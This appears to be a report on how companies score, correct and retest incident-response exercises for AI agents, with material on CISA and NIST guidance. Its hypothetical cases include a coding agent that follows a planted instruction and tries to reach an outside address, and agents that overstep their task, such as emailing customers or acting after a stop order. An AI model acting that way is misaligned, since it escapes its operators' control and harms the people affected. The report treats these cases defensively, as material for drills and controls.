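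AI models could save time but are not yet a safe replacement for human scorers. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) compared how two instructors and two models scored teams' emails from 0 to 2. The instructors differed on 10% of scores and never by more than one point. Their typical difference, weighted towards large gaps, was 16% of the scale. By the same measure, GPT-5.2 differed from the final human scores by 35%. GPT-4o differed by 55%, about as much as random scoring would. Newer models may do better, so a company considering one should first compare it with two trained observers on the company's own material.

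### Comparing exercises of unequal difficulty

Suppose the company finds nine of ten signals in spring and seven of ten in autumn. The drop could easily be due to chance, even if the team has not got worse. If four misses fell at random among 20 equally difficult signals, ten in each exercise, the two scores would differ by at least two about 58% of the time.

The autumn signals may also have been harder. Planners can check by using the same five signals in both exercises, with new names and dates. If the team finds four of these five each time, the whole drop comes from the other signals, which suggests that the autumn ones were harder, though with so few signals the evidence is weak. The check works better if the staff who receive the repeated signals have not seen them before.

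A Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, can estimate each task's difficulty and each team's ability together. *Assessing Team Performance in a Longitudinal Neonatal Resuscitation Simulation Training Program* lists a 16-item teamwork scale that researchers had tested this way. Its reliability was 0.96 for ranking the items by difficulty but 0.77 for distinguishing between those assessed. The method needs many teams attempting the same tasks, so it suits an industry-wide programme better than one company with two exercises a year.

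Participants' own ratings are a poor basis for comparing exercises. In *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments*, participants rated their competence before and after two emergency exercises. The lowest rating beforehand was 1 for the first exercise and 2 for the second. Earlier practice may have taught participants something or only made them more confident, but either way a later group starts from a different baseline.

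### One readiness score or several measures

Managers often want a single number because it fits on a slide, shows at a glance whether results have changed and lets them compare departments. Scores can also motivate people. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) reports that competition encouraged teams to achieve better results, and that the NATO-linked exercise Locked Shields uses scores. Cyber Europe, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, does not use them. Scoring is one of the most troublesome parts of such exercises because it usually depends on the organisers' judgment and the defending teams object.

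Part of the trouble is that somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose two teams receive these marks out of 100:

| | Detection | Containment | Service kept running | Equal weights | Containment counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 62.5 |
| Team B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 72.5 |

With equal weights the teams score the same, though one needs help with containment and the other with detection. Doubling the weight for containment puts Team B ten points ahead, even though neither team did anything differently. In the cyber-range proposal, organisers can set the weights by hand or leave them to be generated automatically. Automatic weights are more consistent, but they still depend on someone's choice about what matters.

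An average score can also hide a dangerous weakness behind strengths elsewhere. One of the nine questions in the SANS readiness questionnaire is whether the limits on an organisation's agents constrain them. A company could do well on the other eight while its agents had access to everything. SANS sensibly describes the result as a rough self-check, not an audit.

A live score can change the exercise. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a live score that combined attacks, service availability and the quality of reporting. Teams saw the total as they worked. Such feedback is useful in training, but in a test of detection, defenders could infer from a sudden fall in the score that they had missed an attack.

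Research on emergency exercises supports choosing measures to fit their purpose. Savoia and colleagues distinguish accountability, which needs standard measures that allow comparison, from improvement, which needs detail about one organisation's failures. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and reached a similar conclusion, finding few exercises that used structured performance indicators for accountability. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* notes a lack of research on whether assessment techniques work or which are better. The case against a single score is therefore based more on how the score is calculated than on trials showing that companies with a profile of measures improve faster.

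Most companies should report the measures separately, with the number of tests behind each one, and set minimum standards that good results on other measures cannot offset. A single score is reasonable for ranking teams that face the same scenario under the same rules, or for tracking repeated runs of one drill. A one-line summary of the coding-agent exercise for an executive should state the most serious failure: "The agent's key still worked 37 minutes after we ordered it to stop."

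## Turning exercise results into better response

In the coding-agent exercise, the service key kept working for 37 minutes after the stop order because the duty analyst did not have permission to revoke it. He tried at 09:44, but only the platform team could revoke service keys, and its administrator was in a meeting. She gave him temporary permission at 10:15, and he revoked the key at 10:18. More training would not shorten this delay, because the analyst already knew what to do, but an after-action report could easily call the problem "slow revocation" and recommend training anyway.

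### From observed failure to verified correction

The company has to find out why the platform team let nobody else revoke the key. The reason might be that six programs shared the key and somebody had once broken the nightly builds by revoking it. In that case, if the company changes only the permission, the next analyst will be able to revoke the key but may be afraid to. The correction therefore has to address both the permission and the risk of breaking the builds.

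| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Key worked for 37 minutes after the stop order on 2 February |
| Cause | On-call analysts had no authority or technical permission to revoke it; six programs shared it |
| Change | On-call analysts may revoke any key an agent has used, without asking; each program gets its own key |
| Owner | Head of platform engineering |
| Deadline | 26 February; until then, a platform administrator is on call every night |
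| Retest | An analyst who missed the exercise revokes a dummy key at night, without warning; every system must refuse it within 10 minutes of the stop order |
| Closure | Head of security closes the item after two different analysts have passed |

"Train all analysts in revoking credentials by March" is a weak correction because every analyst could attend the training and still lack permission to revoke a key. Training is the right fix if an analyst has permission but can't find the command. Even then, the company should test whether the analyst can revoke a key rather than check attendance.

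The first retest may well fail. An analyst might revoke the dummy key after 3 minutes, but one server still accepts it until minute 14 because it rechecks keys only every 15 minutes. Engineers shorten the interval to 5 minutes, and in the next test every system rejects the key by minute 7. The company would have missed the slow server if it had closed the item as soon as it changed the permission.

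A correction can also create a new risk. Anyone who steals an analyst's account could now cut off every agent. The new permission should therefore let analysts revoke keys but not read or create them, and each use should alert a second person.

FedScoop recommends that every delay or missing piece of information lead to a specific correction with someone responsible for it. Companies will usually have to choose which corrections to make first, and managers may then judge progress by the number of closed items. If a company closes 15 of 20 findings, retests 8 of those 15 and passes 6, it has closed 75% of its findings but verified corrections for only 30%.

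### CISA's review of its own leak

In 2026, CISA had to learn from a failure of its own. A contractor had published dozens of CISA's internal credentials in a public code repository, where they stayed for almost six months, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). CISA found out on 15 May, when a reporter asked about them.

CISA later acknowledged in a published review that it had no playbook for an incident involving GitHub and cloud services, so staff spent part of the early response writing one. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because CISA's systems connect with those of many partners. The researcher who found the leak had emailed the contractor and used a reporting platform meant for other problems before contacting the reporter. CISA found no sign that anyone had used the credentials outside its own environments.

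Some of the corrections are easy to test. For example, CISA limited its users' ability to upload to public repositories, which a colleague can check by trying to upload a dummy file. Others, such as "refining" the reporting channels, are vaguer. A testable version would require a stranger's report to reach the duty officer within 30 minutes, whichever published address the stranger uses. CISA has not publicly named owners, deadlines or retests, though it may have set them internally.

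Although the leak was an ordinary security incident rather than an AI incident, a company whose AI agent has copied keys also has to replace them quickly. CISA's experience suggests doing a full replacement before an emergency to measure how long it takes.

### How CISA's exercises produced a playbook

CISA planned to put the lessons of its two 2024 tabletop exercises into a document it then called the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". The second exercise tested a draft and added the views of critical infrastructure operators, who would have to use the playbook from the customer's side. CISA has not published a comparison of the draft and the final version, so outsiders can't trace specific changes to difficulties in the exercise.

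The final version of the JCDC *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* came out on 14 January 2025. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it guides AI providers, developers and adopters in voluntarily sharing AI-related cybersecurity information, mainly about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, with CISA and other partners. The playbook also identifies categories of information that would be useful to critical infrastructure organisations outside the JCDC.

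After the attack on the coding agent, for example, the software company could share the wording of the planted instruction, the address the agent tried to reach and the control that blocked it. Another company could search its own documents and logs for the same signs. The playbook would be less help to the on-call engineer at 09:30, because it covers cooperation between organisations rather than how to stop an agent.

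CISA, the agency behind the playbook, has shrunk since then. About a year into the second Trump administration, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff and effectively closed a division that coordinated with businesses and with state, local and foreign governments. Some organisations had begun to look elsewhere for help. Many of the article's sources were anonymous, but figures from a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 also show a large loss. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to the hearing figures in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Six days after the hearing, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, but it did not say what the total would be.

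CISA may also revise its exercises. Its new strategy, released on 26 October, calls for a review of core services within 60 days and a plan for measuring results within 180, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. It also calls for more modern exercises and less use of "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". The review will matter for AI because concentrating on known adversaries could leave out control incidents, which have no attacker.

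No public evidence shows that the playbook has improved a response, such as a case in which a partner stopped an attack sooner because of a warning received through the JCDC. OpenAI took part in the first exercise, but in July 2026 it discovered its link to the Hugging Face breach by finding stolen credentials, not through a shared report. That isn't a fair test of the playbook, because a company can't share information about an incident it hasn't noticed.

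The October 2026 key practices recommend voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses. These reports go to NIST and the NSA instead, so a team that doesn't yet know whether an attacker was involved may not know which route to use. An exercise can show whether the team reports through both routes or neither.

### Turning near-misses into tests

A near-miss can supply a realistic scenario without anyone being harmed. Suppose the coding agent tries to email 3,000 customers about a bug and fails only because an engineer happened to disconnect the mail tool the week before. The company should first record what prevented the harm. If a control worked as intended, staff need to make sure it keeps working. In this case the company was lucky, so it should remove the agent's permission to send email before planning any exercise.

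The company can then make two different things from the near-miss:

- **A regression test**, which engineers rerun after each change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. Software signs in to a replica with the agent's account and tries to send an email to a dummy address. The mail server should refuse and raise an alert. The test takes seconds and needs no staff.
- **An exercise scenario**, in which the mail tool is connected and 400 messages have already gone out. Staff have to stop the rest, find out who received one and decide what to tell them.

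The regression test checks a known route, while the scenario tests whether people can handle a related event they haven't seen. Planners should change some details in the scenario so that staff who remember the near-miss don't already know the answer. A real incident can be used in the same way, and the replay before restart can become a permanent regression test.

A collection of near-misses is biased towards events that somebody noticed, and it will shrink if managers punish people for reporting. A company can check for both problems by placing five harmless near-misses in a replica over a month and counting how many of them staff recognise and how many they report. If staff recognise four but report only one, the problem is reporting rather than detection.

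Few companies will have enough cases of their own to learn from. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that one organisation's failures often stay unknown to others until they happen again. They propose common formats for describing near-misses, ways for companies to share details without exposing trade secrets, and collections of real incidents for testing playbooks. They also suggest legal protection for companies that share in good faith.

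Independent investigators could supply more cases. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

### When an earlier result becomes obsolete

A company that passed a test in spring may have a different system by autumn. If it holds one exercise a year and its supplier updates the model every two months, the model it tested will be in use for only about two months of that year. Gekker and colleagues similarly note, in discussing information sharing, that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months.

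Some parts of an exercise result stay valid longer than others. For example, a new model doesn't change whether an analyst has permission to revoke a key. The company needs to know which conditions each result depended on so that it can retest only what a change affects. FedScoop advises recording which systems a test covered, when it took place and what it left out.

| Change | Earlier result in doubt | Retest |
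|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the agent oversteps, and whether monitors notice | Repeat runs in a replica; replay old incidents and ordinary runs through the monitor |
| New tool or wider permissions | Whether a stop order closes every route | Stand-down drill that includes the new tool |
| New harness version | Whether logs are complete and the stop command works | Stop one agent and reconstruct its last ten actions |
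| New supplier, or new contract terms | Who answers in an emergency and how fast logs arrive | Call the emergency number and request a sample log, by prior agreement |
| New staff or a new rota | Whether the person on duty has the right access | Newest analyst revokes a dummy key |

A supplier may change a model without announcing it, so staff can run a small set of regression tests every night and compare the results with the previous week's. If an agent that used to ask for approval in 98 of 100 test tasks now asks in only 80, the company has reason to repeat the larger tests, even if the model's name is the same.

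Teams should also retest at regular intervals, because people forget procedures and access rights change unnoticed. A ten-minute drill of the key revocation every three months would take little effort. A company could reasonably hold the full-day exercise once a year, or sooner if it gives its agents a new power such as making payments.

### NIST's plans and the call for validated playbooks

Companies have little AI-specific guidance for building these tests. NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises NIST's May workshop and sets out what the agency wants to write next. Workshop participants described problems with monitoring, containing agents and getting records from vendors. They also called for common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

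These findings are expert opinion. The agenda on NIST's page for the one-day workshop lists only talks, a panel and an hour of group discussion, so nobody tested a response procedure there. The large attendance makes the workshop good evidence of which problems practitioners worry about, but not of which remedies work.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general incident-response guide. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The division follows the two workstreams NIST presented at the workshop. Since responders often can't tell at first which part applies, both should begin with the same steps.

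The roadmap gives no deadlines, and some of it seems to have been out of date when it was published. It lists separate guidance on agents that exceed their task as future work, although the key practices had already covered that subject in October. It also mentions convening a task group, but ExecutiveGov reports that the group's members had already commented on those practices by then.

Tabletop exercises have a limited role in the plan. A new community of practitioners could use them, along with workshops and discussions, to find gaps and help NIST decide what guidance to write. The exercises would be useful at this stage because a discussion can reveal that nobody knows who should call a vendor, but they wouldn't show whether the finished guidance works.

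Gekker and colleagues want "operationally validated" playbooks for different roles, such as the company that provides a model and the company that uses it. Researchers and exercise organisers would test the playbooks before wide use. The tests would cover decisions such as when to stop further training on customer data, withdraw access to a model or return to an older version. Suitable scenarios include stolen models and compromised training systems.

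The agenda draws on interviews with leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and on a later workshop. Participants ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but the subject didn't make the top ten for importance, so they apparently saw playbooks as a cheap improvement rather than the field's most urgent need.

Several of the writers disclose commercial interests in AI security. Gekker and two others work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for vulnerabilities, and the agenda recommends standards for such testing. RAND had independent reviewers examine the work with these interests in mind. The proposal for playbooks is less closely tied to Irregular's business than the proposal for testing standards, though more exercises could still bring the company customers.

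"Operationally validated" has no agreed meaning yet. One reasonable standard would require at least three organisations of different sizes to carry out the playbook in functional exercises, with staff who had no part in writing it. The organisers would publish where people got stuck, correct the playbook and test it again. If only the largest laboratory can follow the procedure, a hospital should not adopt it unchanged.

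NIST can combine the two approaches by using discussion to decide what its guidance should cover, then having organisations try a draft before it publishes the final version. CISA moved towards this in 2024, when participants discussed a draft playbook but did not carry it out on working systems.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

An exercise can reveal a specific fault, and a retest can confirm the repair. A company doesn't need a large study for this. If the key store rejected the analyst's order in February and accepts it in March, the correction worked, at least under the conditions of the test.

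The broader claim is that teams that have practised will handle a new incident better than teams that haven't. Good evidence would come from comparing how similar teams, with and without practice, perform in later incidents or unannounced tests. Research on exercises mostly measures things other than this later performance.

- **Health emergencies.** The port study relied on participants' ratings of their own competence, and without a group that didn't practise nobody can rule out other causes of a rise. The shortage of structured performance indicators that Chambers and colleagues found also makes it hard to compare one exercise with the next.
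- **Cybersecurity.** Borchers and colleagues measured what teams completed during tabletop sessions, which can help improve an exercise but doesn't establish how the same people would respond at work six months later.

CISA's two red-team tests of 2026 don't show whether practice improves response either, because they compare two different organisations rather than one organisation before and after practice. There is better evidence that exercises persuade people to act. The 1997 Pentagon exercise, for instance, helped bring about a new military command, though that organisational change is not a measured improvement in response.

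A randomised trial could test the broader claim. Half of a group of security shifts, chosen at random, would practise now and the rest six months later. Between the two rounds of practice, controllers would give every shift the same unannounced signal and record whether anyone recognised it within an hour. Suppose 8 of 10 practised shifts succeeded and 5 of 10 unpractised shifts did. If practice made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 35% of the time. The trial would need about 40 shifts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 80%. Few companies have that many shifts, but an industry group could run the trial across several companies.

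Even strong results from hospitals would transfer only partly to AI. Clear handovers and knowing who can make decisions probably help in any emergency. But a hospital can practise for the same kind of injury year after year, whereas a new AI model may act faster, use different tools or respond differently to a stop order. So skill at spotting one agent's errors may become outdated sooner than skill at passing on a warning.

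### The danger of empty compliance

Some organisations hold exercises mainly because they are required to. Hurley notes in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that the security standard for payment cards and the US health-privacy law HIPAA both require regular tests of incident-response plans. A company can meet such a requirement by choosing an easy scenario, discussing it for an hour and filing the attendance list. It may avoid harder tests because a written record of failure could embarrass managers or help an opponent in court.

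The same could happen to AI exercises. National Law Review reports that the key practices recommend drills. If courts and insurers treat the practices as a benchmark, companies will want proof that they held the drills, and a certificate is the easiest proof to get.

Supporters of compulsory exercises can fairly reply that many companies would never find the time without a rule. Even a poor exercise may reveal a wrong telephone number. But a poor exercise can also do harm if executives take the certificate as proof that they could stop an agent, and therefore give the agent wider access.

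The rule can reduce the problem by requiring a company to show the correction for each serious finding and the result of the retest, as well as the date of the exercise. Someone outside the team could choose the scenario. A regulator could also promise not to punish a company for a failure found in an exercise if the company repairs it by an agreed date. Without some protection like this, staff may respond to stricter reporting only by writing milder findings.

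An insurer or board member can learn a lot about a company's exercises by asking to see its most recent failed retest. A company that has held exercises for three years and can't produce one has probably been setting itself easy tests, though it may be exceptionally well prepared.
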